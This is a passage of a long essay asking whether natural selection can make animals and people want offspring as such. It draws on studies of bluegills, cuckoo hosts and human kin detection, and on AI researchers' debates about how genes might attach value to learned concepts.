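Both experiments are separation tests. The first lowered the apparent paternity without changing the real one, and the second did the reverse. In each case the guards followed the cues available at that stage. Their behaviour tracks the third level much more closely than the mouse's does, because it depends on the young themselves as well as on the male's history. But the mechanism only needs to reach the first level, because a male could behave this way if he tended to guard whatever is in his nest, less strongly after seeing a sneaker and more strongly after detecting a familiar smell.

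Neff's results could mean that a male bluegill cares about the cues for their own sake, or that he wants offspring but can judge paternity only by these cues, since he would make the same mistakes either way. The first explanation is simpler and therefore preferable, because it accounts for the results without a concept of paternity and nothing else in these experiments requires one.

### Reed warblers and the cuckoo

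A cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the young cuckoo pushes the warblers' own eggs or chicks out of the nest. The warblers then feed the cuckoo for weeks, until it is several times their size.

*Signals of Need in Parent–Offspring Communication and Their Exploitation by the Common Cuckoo* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) shows how a cuckoo chick gets enough food. Reed warblers raising their own chicks use two signals to adjust how much food they bring: the total area of open mouth they see and the rate of begging calls they hear. Hungrier chicks call faster and older chicks have larger mouths, so together the signals are a good guide to how much food the brood needs.

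A cuckoo chick needs about as much food as a whole brood of warblers, but it has only one mouth. Although that mouth is large, its area falls further short of the combined area of four warbler mouths as the chicks grow. The cuckoo also calls extremely fast, so it sounds like many chicks at once. The warbler parents combine mouth area and calling rate as they would for their own young, so the fast calls make up for the smaller mouth area.

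*Nestling Cuckoos Exploit Hosts with Begging Calls That Mimic a Brood* (1998), an earlier paper by the same researchers, showed that the calls matter independently of the chick's size. The researchers put a single blackbird chick, about as large as a cuckoo, in a reed warbler's nest. The warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo chick. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played the calls of either a cuckoo or a brood of reed warblers, the adult warblers brought the blackbird about as much food as a cuckoo gets.

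A cuckoo chick in a warbler's nest is a natural separation test. Feeding it contributes nothing to the warblers' reproduction, and they might have time to nest again if they abandoned it. They still feed it because their care depends on the first-level signs of mouths and calls in the nest. As with Lettvin's frog, however, the mistake doesn't reveal a preference, because nobody has shown that a warbler can tell the chick isn't its own, even though it can certainly see that the chick is enormous.

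Many warblers reject odd-looking eggs, so they can make some use of appearance, yet they still feed cuckoo chicks. In 1993, Arnon Lotem suggested in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* that learning what one's own chicks look like could be worse than accepting every chick, even for a bird capable of learning it. A parent might learn from its first brood. If a cuckoo has already thrown out that brood, the parent learns that its chicks look like cuckoos and may reject its real chicks for the rest of its life. A bird that learns from its first clutch of eggs runs less risk, since some of its own eggs are usually still there beside the cuckoo's.

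### How people detect siblings

People have the concept of a sibling and are usually told who theirs are, but they also seem to have a mechanism that detects siblings from cues. In *The Architecture of Human Kin Detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) looked for those cues. They asked several hundred young adults about their childhoods, how much they helped each sibling and how they felt about incest. The measures of helping included recent favours and willingness to donate a kidney.

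The researchers expected two cues to matter. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. Only older siblings can use this cue, because younger ones weren't yet born when the older ones were babies. The second is the number of childhood years spent living together, which both older and younger siblings can use.

The results fitted this asymmetry. Among people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a newborn, those who had lived with the sibling longer were more willing to help and more disgusted by the thought of sex with them. Older siblings who had seen this care showed both responses strongly, however long they had lived together. Because the same cues predicted both responses, the researchers suggested that the brain computes one estimate of relatedness for each familiar person and uses it for both.

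Familiarity alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since the same number of years together had different effects depending on what the older child had seen. Ordinary beliefs might explain it, because a child who sees a new baby arrive has good reason to believe it is a sibling and may treat it accordingly. The study also relied on people's own reports, and their childhoods could not be randomly assigned.

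Adopted siblings and stepsiblings help to separate the cue of living together from the belief that one is genetically related. *Does Morality Have a Biological Basis?* (2003) found that how long people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex predicted how wrong they thought sibling incest was, even when the sibling was not a genetic relative. The lack of attraction between children raised together on kibbutzim is similar evidence. Both findings come closer to separating the cue from the belief than the animal cases do, because the people involved knew who their relatives were.

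The sibling mechanism reaches the second level, since it attaches care to a particular person who remains the same person when out of sight. It contributes to the fifth level, inclusive fitness, but the feelings it produces don't need to involve any thought of genes or descendants. People also have other motives. Someone might donate a kidney to a stepsister out of affection that grew over years of living together, or because he thinks families should look after each other.

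### How closely cues can track offspring

Cue-based mechanisms can be accurate to within a few days, as in the mouse, or let a father revise his care after hatching, as in the bluegill. They can combine several signals and respond differently to the same individual in different contexts. In principle, selection could keep adding cues until an animal's care almost always went to its own young in the conditions its ancestors lived in. An observer in those conditions would have trouble distinguishing this animal from one that wanted offspring as such.

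This accuracy has limits even in natural conditions. An additional cue helps only if it prevents enough mistakes to outweigh its drawbacks, and a parent that is too suspicious will sometimes reject its own young. A male mouse that kills his own litter loses more than one that spares an unrelated litter, because he loses existing offspring rather than a chance to breed sooner. Selection can therefore leave a mechanism that makes many errors of the less harmful kind.

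The other limit is on the form of information an animal can use. A male bluegill can use the smell of fry because responding to it benefited his ancestors. A man who reads in a letter that a DNA test has ruled him out as a child's father may change his behavior, even though the child looks, sounds and smells the same. His ancestors never received such a letter, so for it to affect him, he has to connect it with what he already believes about conception and who the child's father is.

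## What a brain must represent before it can pursue offspring

Anything that pursues offspring deliberately needs concepts, because it has to represent a child that it can't see and that often doesn't exist yet. Which concepts it needs depends on how abstract its goal is.

### Concepts for each level of abstraction

The first level, responding to signs of an infant, requires none of these concepts. To care for a particular infant, the second level, an animal must represent an individual who persists over time. A seal that could not do this would lose interest in her pup whenever it went behind a rock, or would care for whichever pup was nearest.

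The third-level goal, having children, concerns individuals who don't exist yet, so the agent needs a concept of birth. Without it, an animal can care for an infant once it appears but can't prepare for it beforehand. The agent also has to represent some children as its own, because otherwise a neighbour's baby would satisfy the goal just as well. A mother can get this from the concept of birth, since her child is the one that came out of her body. The third level demands more of males, because a father has no such event to go by. Unless he can rely on a custom such as marriage to identify his children, he needs to know that mating leads to birth months later, remember which females he mated with, and have some idea whether they mated with other males.

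Knowing that mating causes birth also lets both sexes plan. A female who doesn't know this may want another baby, but she can't mate in order to have one or avoid males to prevent a pregnancy.

The fourth level, wanting surviving descendants, requires applying the relation between parent and child more than once, to a child's child and so on. A parent who couldn't do this would be as content with a sterile son as with a fertile one. Wanting the family line to continue only requires distinguishing some descendants from none, but wanting as many as possible also requires comparing totals decades in the future.

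Inclusive fitness also counts the offspring of other kin, weighted by relatedness. An agent pursuing it has to work out who shares parents or grandparents with whom, discount each relative accordingly, and estimate how many extra offspring its help would produce. Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter*, on Read the Sequences, that relatedness concerns only the gene variants that differ within a population, not the share of all genes that two individuals have in common, since people share 95% of theirs with chimpanzees. But a person could use the weights without understanding this, by following a rule that a sister's child counts half as much as one's own.

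| Representation | What fails without it | Levels that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals who persist over time | Care stops when the infant is out of sight, or moves to another infant | 2 to 5 |
| Birth | Nobody can prepare for a child who does not exist yet | 3 to 5 |
| Link from mating to birth | Nobody can mate in order to have a child, and fathers can't work out which children are theirs | 3 to 5, for planning conception |
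| One's own parentage | Any child would do as well as one's own | 3 to 5 |
| Descent beyond one generation | A sterile child is as good as a fertile one | 4 and 5 |
| Number | Five grandchildren are no better than two | 4 if the aim is to have many; always 5 |
| Relatedness through other kin | Nobody can weigh a sister's children against their own | 5 only |

An agent can want a child without knowing that mating causes birth. A woman who believes that spirits send babies may want one and pray for it. The prayer won't raise her fertility, but her wish could affect how many children she has if it leads her to take care during pregnancy or to keep a newborn in a bad year.

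### Whether other animals know that mating causes birth

In Scientific American's *What Animals Know about Where Babies Come from*, the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth argues that no animal besides humans knows where babies come from. She begins with Koko, a captive gorilla who had learned some sign language. In a popular video, Koko's caretaker showed her a notepad with four ways she could become a mother. One was to add an infant to her household, and another was to bring in two adult females to have babies with her male companion. Koko tapped the option with the two females, and the caretaker treated this as a choice. Dunsworth watched other videos and noticed that Koko seemed to tap every symbol anyone showed her, so the tap was not evidence of what she understood.

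There is no research on whether animals understand reproduction, so Dunsworth argues from their other abilities. Conception is invisible, so understanding it requires representing a hidden cause. Work by the primatologist Daniel Povinelli suggests that chimpanzees have trouble with hidden causes. Some learned to sort objects by the effort it took to lift them, but they did no better than chance when they had to sort objects without lifting them first. The delay between mating and birth is a further obstacle. Apes save tools for later, but researchers have observed them planning only a few days ahead at most, and an ape's pregnancy lasts nearly as long as a woman's. Apes also have no language in which to tell each other that mating leads to birth, so each would have to discover it alone.

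Even a very clever ape would find it hard to work out alone that mating leads to birth. Most matings don't lead to a birth, and years may pass between one birth and the next. An adult female who mates often will have mated some months before almost anything that happens to her, so a birth would not stand out as something that follows mating.

Dunsworth also describes what apes might do if they knew that mating causes pregnancy. Males might stay with a female until she gave birth, and females who wanted to avoid pregnancy might hide while fertile. Wild apes don't do these things, which is reasonable evidence that they don't combine this knowledge with a preference for or against having young. It doesn't show that they lack the knowledge, because an ape that knew but didn't care would behave as apes do now.

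Dunsworth and Anne Buchanan call the knowledge that sex makes babies "reproductive consciousness". In passages quoted in Wheat & Tares' *Sex Makes Babies* (2017), they argue that only humans have it, and that it is how people know they are related as grandparents, parents, siblings and children. Further extracts, in *I think I know where babies come from, therefore I am human* (2018), discuss an apparent counterexample, which is that male chimpanzees and baboons are less likely to kill an infant if they have mated with the female it clings to. This may be because mating builds a bond between the male and the female, rather than because the male judges that he could be the father.

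Assamese macaques are a more impressive case. Gangestad and Dinh (2022), in *Women's Estrus and Extended Sexuality*, report that males identify their own young much better than chance, based on past sexual relations with the mothers, and protect them from other males. As with the male mouse, a lasting effect of mating on the male's behaviour might be enough to explain this.

Dunsworth and Buchanan conclude that a monkey without reproductive consciousness can't have the concept of a father. That seems right, but the argument doesn't extend to mothers. A female who has given birth several times, and has seen others do so, could in principle have a concept of her own young without knowing that mating produced them. She could then have a third-level goal without knowing about conception, though nobody has shown that any female ape or monkey has such a goal.

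### Children's theories

People have to learn where babies come from too. Zoldosova and Prokop (2007), in *Primary Pupils' Preconceptions About Child Prenatal Development*, summarise several studies of how they learn this. In Nagy's study of children aged four to ten, some thought that life has no beginning and others that it begins without a mother. Most knew that babies come from their mothers, but only children over eight said that the father had a role.

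In 1975 Anne Bernstein and Philip Cowan distinguished six levels in children's understanding of where babies come from. Children at the lowest level think the baby has always existed, in the mother's belly or somewhere else. At the next level they think that somebody makes babies, much as people manufacture things. Later they mention a loving relationship, sex and the joining of material from two parents, but emphasize the relationship, and after that they rely on physical causes alone. Some then decide that a complete embryo already exists inside one germ cell and that sex only provides the conditions for it to grow. Only children at the top level understand that the embryo begins at conception, with genetic material from both parents. "To get a baby, you go to the store and buy a duck", says a four-year-old called Susan, quoted in Bernstein and Cowan's later paper *Children's conceptions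 of birth and sexuality* (1981).

Bernstein and Cowan thought that a child's general ability to reason about causes mattered more than what the child had heard. But information must matter too, since children can't observe conception. Zoldosova and Prokop asked 20 primary school pupils to draw a baby's development before birth. Seven drew an egg and sperm, and five of them were in the fourth grade, a year after the subject came up at school.

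According to *Love and Truth*, a review of research on families formed through assisted reproduction, most children have a biological concept of family by around seven, years before they can have children and early enough to use it as adults. But children learn much of this concept from other people, so it could not have been common among human ancestors until someone had worked it out and could explain it to others.

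### Spirits and several fathers

Anthropologists disagree about whether every human society knew that sex causes pregnancy. Bronisław Malinowski, who lived in the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea during the First World War, reported that the islanders denied men any part in conception. They said that the spirit of a dead relative entered a woman and became a child, and that sex only opened the way. Edmund Leach argued in *Virgin Birth* (1966) that anthropologists had mistaken religious doctrine for ignorance. A Catholic who affirms the virgin birth knows how other babies are made, and Leach thought the same could be true of people who talk about spirits. Melford Spiro defended the literal reading. The islanders traced descent through mothers, so a doctrine that left fathers out would have suited their kinship system whether or not they knew the facts.

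Even on Malinowski's reading, the Trobrianders lacked only the idea that mating leads to birth and the idea of biological fatherhood, which depends on it. They had concepts of birth, motherhood and family lines spanning many generations, so a Trobriand woman could have wanted descendants, and a man could have wanted his sister's line to flourish.

Many peoples in lowland South America believe that a child can have several fathers. Stephen Beckerman and Paul Valentine's *Cultures of Multiple Fathers* (2002) is about these beliefs. Skepchick's *The Evolutionary Psychology of Promiscuity* (2014) draws on Beth Conklin's research to describe the ideas of the Wari' of Brazil, who hold that a fetus needs semen repeatedly to grow strong. They believe that conception continues throughout pregnancy and that every man who has sex with the woman contributes.

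This idea is biologically wrong, but the men it picks out will often include the genetic father. Like an imperfect cue, it could therefore be accurate enough for selection to favour caring about one's children, even where people were mistaken about what makes a child theirs.

### Burley's hypothesis about hidden ovulation

Understanding conception can also reduce the number of children someone has, because a woman who knows that sex leads to pregnancy can act on any reasons she has to avoid it. The biologist Nancy Burley built a hypothesis on this in 1979. Baboons and many other primates have conspicuous sexual swellings around ovulation. Women have no such sign and usually don't know when they are ovulating.

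*Newsflash women threaten men* (Society for Menstrual Cycle Research, 2011) reports Burley's view that explanations centred on men had ignored women's own ignorance of when they were fertile. She proposed that human ancestors became clever enough to count days, and that many women would have chosen to give birth less often or not at all. Women who could tell when they were fertile could have abstained then, and would have left fewer children than women who couldn't. Selection therefore made ovulation harder to notice, she argued.

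*Is Low Male Fertility Adaptive?* puts the share of randomly timed intercourse that falls outside the fertile days at roughly 75%. A woman who could recognise the fertile days could therefore have avoided most pregnancies by giving up only about a quarter of the sex she would otherwise have had.

If Burley is right, selection has already acted on minds that understood reproduction, and as a result women lost the ability to tell when they were ovulating. Selection could also have produced a wish for children strong enough to outweigh the pain and danger of childbirth. Hidden ovulation may have been easier to evolve, since a gene that weakens a bodily sign doesn't have to act on any concept. But a wish for children would still have given women more descendants, because a woman who can't tell when she is ovulating can still refuse sex altogether, end a pregnancy or abandon a newborn.

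The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive. *Self-Deception about Fecundity in Women* (2020), which models it, starts from three findings: women generally cannot tell when they are fertile, the timing of ovulation varies widely, and people unconsciously give off and respond to cues of fertility. Women's desire changes with their cycle. Gangestad and Dinh cite a study of about three million women in which sex was 3–5% more likely around ovulation than in the middle of the following phase. That difference would be too small to help a woman avoid conception. However, women can learn to recognise fertile days from changes in cervical mucus, so selection has not removed all the information.

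Alan Dixson, a specialist in primate reproduction, raises a more serious objection. The great majority of monkeys and apes have sex on some infertile days, and Dixson infers that females stopped confining sex to the fertile period about 50 million years ago, in an early ancestor of monkeys and apes. That ancestor was certainly not counting the days of its cycle. Burley's supporters could reply that hiding ovulation was a separate, later change. But sexual swellings evolved at least three times among Old World primates, so human ancestors may never have had a conspicuous sign of ovulation to lose.

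The leading rival explanation, which Richard Alexander and Katharine Noonan proposed in 1979, is that a man who couldn't tell when a woman was fertile had to keep having sex with her throughout her cycle, and so stayed to help with the children. A computer simulation in *Why did concealed ovulation evolve?* gave this little support. Simulated females who hid ovulation had more offspring than those who advertised it, but only if advertisers were less attractive on their infertile days, and even then the difference was very small. Hiding it worked much better when females could attack neighbours who showed signs of ovulating, which suggests that women may have evolved to hide ovulation from each other. This worked only if attacks harmed the victim but did little harm to the attacker, so the simulation supports rivalry between females as a possible cause without showing that it was the actual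 one.

These rival hypotheses can also partly explain why the woman herself doesn't know when she is ovulating. Any swelling or smell obvious to other people would have been obvious to her too, so selection to hide ovulation from them would have hidden much of it from her as a by-product. Burley's hypothesis remains possible, but it is weak evidence that women understood conception early enough for selection to respond.

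### The missing-concept argument

The women in Burley's hypothesis needed to know where babies come from, but they didn't need a concept of inclusive fitness, which nobody had until the twentieth century. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, built an argument on the lack of this concept in an online exchange about whether evolution is a good guide to AI training. Suppose a gene would lead people to value inclusive fitness if they had the concept. Ancestral people never had it, so the gene could not have changed their behaviour in that way, and selection could not have favoured the gene for that effect. Brain wiring that evolved for other reasons might still lead people to value inclusive fitness once they learned about it, but Pope thinks this would be an enormous coincidence. He compares it to landing a plane at a particular airport by choosing only the shape of its fuselage at take-off, without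 knowing where the airport is.

The argument is convincing for inclusive fitness in the strict sense. Yudkowsky notes in his essay that even an ancestor who had come up with the concept would have pursued fitness badly, because biologists have only recently begun to understand the full range of causes of reproductive success.

A concept can guide behaviour without being scientific, though, and James Payor's reply to Pope depends on this. Payor thinks ancestral people had a concept, or at least a sense, of having many descendants and a powerful family. He adds that he values some of these things himself.

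Ancient literature supports him as far back as it goes. In Genesis, God promises Abraham descendants as numerous as the stars, which would be a strange promise to record if readers couldn't imagine having many descendants or saw nothing good in it. The idea must be older than the text, but nobody knows how much older. The older it is, the more time selection could have had to act on it. At 25 years per generation, there have been only 100 generations if people began thinking about their descendants 2,500 years ago, but 4,000 if they were already doing so 100,000 years ago.

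Pope accepted that ancestral people had concepts somewhat related to inclusive fitness, and said people are more likely to value these concepts than inclusive fitness itself. His argument therefore doesn't apply to the third and fourth levels, having children and having surviving descendants. Selection could have favoured a desire for either if genes had a way to make people value the concept, and if those who valued it left more descendants than those who relied on drives alone. Payor's reply doesn't address either condition.

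It also doesn't reach the fifth level, although it comes fairly close. A woman might care most about her own children, less about her nieces and still less about her cousins, and want them all to have large families. In a village where everybody knew their kin, she would often act in line with Hamilton's rule without having heard of genes.

Family power is a poorer match for inclusive fitness. A landowner who leaves everything to one son may keep his family powerful but end up with fewer grandchildren, because the younger sons can't afford to marry. Pope gives the example of sperm donation. A man who cared only about inclusive fitness would be eager to donate, because he could have many genetic children while giving up little. But those children would grow up in other families and add nothing to the power of his, so he would have no reason to donate if that power were all he cared about.

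## Whether genes can attach value to a learned concept

Suppose people 100,000 years ago already had a concept of having children. Selection could favour a desire for children only if some genetic difference also made people value what the concept stands for. It is hard to see how a genetic difference could do this, because genes influence a brain by building it, and the child learns the concept years later.

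An explanation of how genes lead people to value things could account for a father's worry about his daughter while she is at school, but not for a childless woman's desire to have a baby. The father has seen, heard and held his daughter nearly every day of her life, whereas the child the woman wants doesn't exist yet.

### The inaccessibility argument

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that genes can't attach value directly to most learned concepts. He began with a problem in AI, in which engineers want a neural network to value trees. The network will form a concept of a tree as it trains, but the engineers can't write code in advance that reads the network's estimate of how many trees there are, because they don't know which parts of the network will store the concept or in what form.

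Turner thinks the same problem arises for genes:

1. People learn concepts such as death and family from experience. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, probably stores most of them, and its fine connections probably start out more or less random.
2. The particular neurons that come to store a concept therefore differ from person to person. Even the broad area that handles language varies.
3. To respond to a concept, an innate circuit would need connections to the neurons that store it.
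4. So genes can't specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death or about their family.

Unlike the cells that represent a learned concept, the cells that carry signals from the eye develop in much the same place in everyone, so genes could specify a circuit that detects a cute face and triggers pleasure. Turner thinks human values grow out of fairly simple circuits of this kind, combined with learning. He accepts that genes indirectly influence every adult value.

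This is compatible with the father loving his daughter. One commenter suggested that the brain could store the face it sees most often in early childhood, or the faces of people with a certain smell, and link them to reward. Turner agreed that genes could build such a circuit, and denied only that it would locate the learned concept of family. He also said that love for family doesn't seem very inaccessible, partly because some family members are usually close enough to see and hear. That reason doesn't apply to the childless woman, who can't see or hear the child she wants.

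One reply to Turner is that concepts may form in predictable places. If everyone learns to detect edges first, then shapes, then people, the concept of a person might end up in roughly the same position relative to the others. Turner answers that the cortex of people blind from birth is organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual position would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about other people. A commenter objected that nobody knows how the brain's physical layout relates to the concepts it stores, so the differences in blind people might not matter. The example still counts against a circuit wired to the simplest kind of fixed location but, as Turner accepts, it doesn't rule out one that finds the concept in some other way.

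He gave a less than 4% chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he gave an 8% chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events. He later lowered this to 3%, partly because of arguments that the psychologist Daniel Lehrman made in the 1950s. Konrad Lorenz had treated a chick's pecking as innate, but Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to the embryo's movements. This is a weak reason for the change, because the research shows that experience can contribute to an apparently innate behaviour but provides little evidence about whether genes can access a concept.

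Turner sums up the possibilities in a trilemma, of which at least one part must be true:

- Finding a learned concept in a brain or network is a soluble problem, and evolution solved it.
- Evolution solved it in a way that AI researchers can't copy.
- Genes can't directly reach the vast majority of interesting human thoughts and concepts.

He believes the third. But even if genes can't attach value to the vast majority of learned concepts, they might be able to for a few, and having offspring would be a strong candidate because it matters so much to selection.

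### A small genome and a large brain

A related argument compares the amount of information in the genome with the amount in the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or roughly three-quarters of a gigabyte. Now suppose the cortex has 10 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron from 10 billion takes about 33 bits, so a full list of connections would take:

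10¹⁰ × 10⁴ × 33 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 400 terabytes, or more than 500,000 times the size of the genome. Jacob Cannell, another AI researcher, uses similar figures in the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, a 2022 essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. Cannell concludes that people must learn most of what is complex in their thinking.

Genes can't list the brain's connections one by one, but a short rule, such as "connect each cell to its nearest neighbours", can produce a huge number of them. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome rather than produced by clever learning. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023) applies the idea to artificial networks. Its method compresses a network's connections into a much smaller "genome", then expands this into starting connections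 that let a new network perform well without further training.

The comparison of sizes limits how much detail genes can specify, but not which details. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, guesses in the discussion of *The heritability of human values* that the brain's innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code to describe, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. A desire for children might take up very little of that code. Turner's argument is a more serious obstacle because it concerns where the concept is in the brain. Spare room in the genome doesn't help if genes can't specify that location.

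### Imprinting and proxy matching

Cannell thinks that evolution has many times solved the problem of how genes can locate a learned concept in the brain, by a method he calls proxy matching. Genes specify a crude detector that responds to roughly the right things at a particular stage of development. Any learned representation that is active at the same time as the detector becomes linked to the detector's output and gradually takes over its role. The detector can be much simpler than the learned concept because it only has to distinguish that concept from the others the brain has at that stage.

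His main example is imprinting. Ducklings and goslings become attached to a conspicuous object, most readily about 13 to 16 hours after hatching, and then follow it around. In nature the object is nearly always their mother, but captive birds have become attached to people, boots and boxes. Eckhard Hess found in laboratory studies that young birds formed stronger attachments when they had to run further to keep up.

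In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues at Cambridge showed that imprinting in domestic chicks has an innate part and a learned part. Chicks reared in darkness came to prefer a stuffed hen to a red box, although they had never seen either. The preference depended on the head and neck, and a stuffed polecat, a predator, attracted them about as well as a hen. Chicks with damage to one region of the forebrain could not learn to recognise a particular object, but they still preferred the hen. So a chick seems to have a rough innate preference for things with a head and neck, and a separate system that learns what its own mother looks like.

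Byrnes has sketched how the two parts could be connected. The innate detector sends a training signal to neurons that receive input from the areas where learning takes place. During the critical period, these neurons adjust until they respond strongly to whatever the gosling is looking at. The adjustment then stops, so they go on responding to that individual. Genes specify a fixed route from these neurons to innate circuits that make it rewarding to stay close, while learning determines what activates the route. Byrnes offers this only as a plausible design and says he knows little about geese.

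Turner doesn't accept imprinting as a counterexample, because the detector responds to something the bird can see, which was always accessible to the genes. He asks what could serve as the proxy for a more abstract idea, such as being cheated, and finds every candidate he can think of implausible. Cannell replies that proxy matching is reasonably reliable only in a normal early environment.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Imprinting leads nearly all goslings in the wild to follow the right bird, which is enough for selection to favour it, even though it doesn't give genes a general way to find the concept of a mother in a brain.

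A mechanism of this kind could also lead a father to value his daughter. Cannell suggests that the brain estimates kinship from how much of the cortex it devotes to modelling a person, and that this amount depends mainly on how familiar the person is. The father's brain would then treat his daughter as close kin, but it would treat an adopted daughter the same way.

His daughter also changes as she grows. If his attachment had become fixed on her appearance as a newborn, it would fade within a few years. The circuit could instead keep learning, updating to her current appearance each time it recognised her. But then it would be training itself on its own output, and a few mistakes could lead to more. Byrnes raises this problem for geese, and suggests that an older bird might switch to another mechanism, such as a preference for familiar companions.

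Proxy matching helps less with the case of the childless woman, because the detector and the right concept have to be active at the same time. Cannell allows for chains of several steps. He thinks jealousy may begin with innate cues that attract one person to another. Further cues, such as smiles and eye contact, then help pick out the idea that the person one desires is attracted to someone else. A similar chain might start with babies' faces and arrive at the concept of a baby. Reaching the concept of having a baby would require a signal that distinguishes having one from being near one, and a woman who has never had a child has no obvious signal like that.

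Another of Turner's commenters proposed that genes could pick out a concept through examples. For instance, the brain might contain a few compressed images of trees and search for the neurons that respond most strongly to all of them. More abstract concepts could be picked out by their relation to other things. Death, for example, follows serious illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Pope doubted this, because cultures have very different ideas of death and children often have to be told that it is bad. The commenter answered that people everywhere agree on the essentials, including that the dead can no longer do much.

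Under this proposal, genes could directly attach value to a childless woman's concept of having a child. She may have seen each of her sisters have a child after a swollen belly and labour. But her brain would need innate ways to recognise these events and a way to search for the concept that connects them, and nobody has found either.

### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Byrnes has developed the most detailed account of how innate signals could attach value to learned concepts. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that he divides the brain into two interacting systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with random connections and builds a person's understanding of the world. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify, such as those for hunger and, in mice, for parenting.

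His paper *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a revision of his 2024 essay, is about what he calls the symbol-grounding problem. To the steering system, everything a person has learned is a large collection of unlabelled patterns. The pattern that represents having just been insulted has to trigger the appropriate innate reaction, although nothing marks it as the pattern for an insult.

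Byrnes's solution starts with innate detectors for simple sights, sounds and smells. One might respond to the way a spider scuttles, though it would sometimes respond to a centipede and would miss a spider that kept still. When the detector fires, it also trains a predictor, a group of neurons that takes input from the learning system and learns to anticipate the detector's signal. Afterwards the person feels nervous when somebody tells him there is a spider behind him, even though he can't see it.

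A standard learning rule shows how a predictor could come to respond to the right concept. Its output, y, is the sum of the weights of all the concepts that are currently active. After each experience, the weight of every active concept changes by:

Δw = η(s − y)

Here s is the innate signal and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change. Suppose that holding a baby produces a pleasure signal of 1, that η is 0.2 and that all the weights start at zero. The father holds his daughter in the kitchen, and the weights for "my daughter" and "kitchen" both rise to 0.2. He then holds her in the garden. The prediction is now 0.2, which is 0.8 too low, so the weight for his daughter rises by 0.2 × 0.8, to 0.36. Later he is in the kitchen without her. The predictor predicts 0.2 but gets no pleasure signal, so the weight for the kitchen falls to 0.16. Over time, most of the value goes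 to the daughter, because she is what the pleasurable experiences have in common.

A critic raised a similar problem with Byrnes, asking why a person doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes after a spider lands on one in a dark basement. Byrnes replied that the person does, but too slightly to notice, and that seeing other bikes without spiders would probably remove the effect. He also thinks detecting a spider draws attention to it, so the person is mostly thinking about the spider when the predictor learns.

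*Neuroscience of human social instincts* uses the same parts to explain how people respond to each other's feelings. For example, one predictor learns to recognise the concept of stress when a person is stressed and attending to his own body. When he notices a friend, he briefly stops attending to his body. If she looks worried, the concept becomes active and the predictor responds, even though he isn't stressed. The predictor's learning rate is zero at such moments, so it doesn't learn from this mismatch that the concept is irrelevant. The steering system therefore receives a signal about his friend's feelings. Another circuit makes someone's pleasure feel good to him if he regards them as a friend, and bad if he regards them as an enemy.

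Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about attention and about reading other people's feelings. He calls his proposals for particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

If this account is broadly right, genes can lead the father to pursue his daughter's welfare as a goal. He can picture her alone at a bus stop at night, feel uneasy because his predictors respond to the thought, and set out to collect her. Some of the value may also attach to the general concept "my child", which is often active when he is with her. A second child would then matter to him before it was born. If he learned that his daughter was not genetically his, he might have mixed feelings, since she might no longer fit the general concept but would still be the girl he had brought up.

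The account also partly explains why a childless woman might want a baby. She has probably enjoyed being with other people's babies, so her predictors may respond to the concept of a baby. Byrnes points out that the thoughts "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" overlap because both involve the concept of juggling. Similarly, the thought of having a baby herself overlaps with her memories of her sister's baby and may feel good for that reason. Teenagers also want sex before they have had it, probably because they already respond to other people's bodies.

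However, this gives her a reason to want a baby around, but no particular reason to want her own. Adopting a child or moving in with a sister who has one might satisfy her equally well. Byrnes also proposes an innate drive to feel liked and admired, but what she had to do to win admiration would depend on the people around her. In a village that admires mothers, the drive could make her want a child of her own, while in a convent it could make her want to remain celibate.

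Byrnes himself doubts that genes can single out very abstract goals. He argues that status as such can't be an innate goal, because a mechanism that makes people seek status will also make them follow norms, want credit and take pride in what they do. Genes would have similar difficulty producing a desire for children of one's own, though less so in women who have already had a child, because pregnancy, birth and breastfeeding produce strong bodily signals that go with having one's own child. Status has no comparable signals.

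### Control systems older than the cortex

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, argues that Turner's account starts too late in evolution. Organisms found food, avoided danger and reproduced long before the cortex evolved, and some still do so without neurons. Their bodies already contained control systems for many of the things that matter to fitness. When the cortex evolved, genes therefore did not have to locate goals among its learned concepts. They could connect the cortex to these older systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state.

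On this view, the cortex learns to predict bodily signals along with everything else, so many of its concepts are tied to them from the start. A person's heart races when he sees, or merely imagines, a stranger with a weapon. Similarly, when the body lacks food, the older system in effect sets "not hungry" as the state to aim for, and the cortex learns that bread, shops and money help to bring it about. Kulveit thinks that genes can point to sex or love for family fairly easily this way.

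Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this possibility. But he asked how anyone knows that these connections give genes access to abstract concepts, and he didn't see how bodily signals would make love for family easier to produce.

The older control systems solve part of the problem, but they can only pass on the goals they already have. A bacterium reproduces by growing and dividing. It has mechanisms that regulate its size and when it divides, but nothing in it represents its descendants. Connecting a cortex to a system like that would let the cortex influence growth or division, but would not give it the goal of having offspring.

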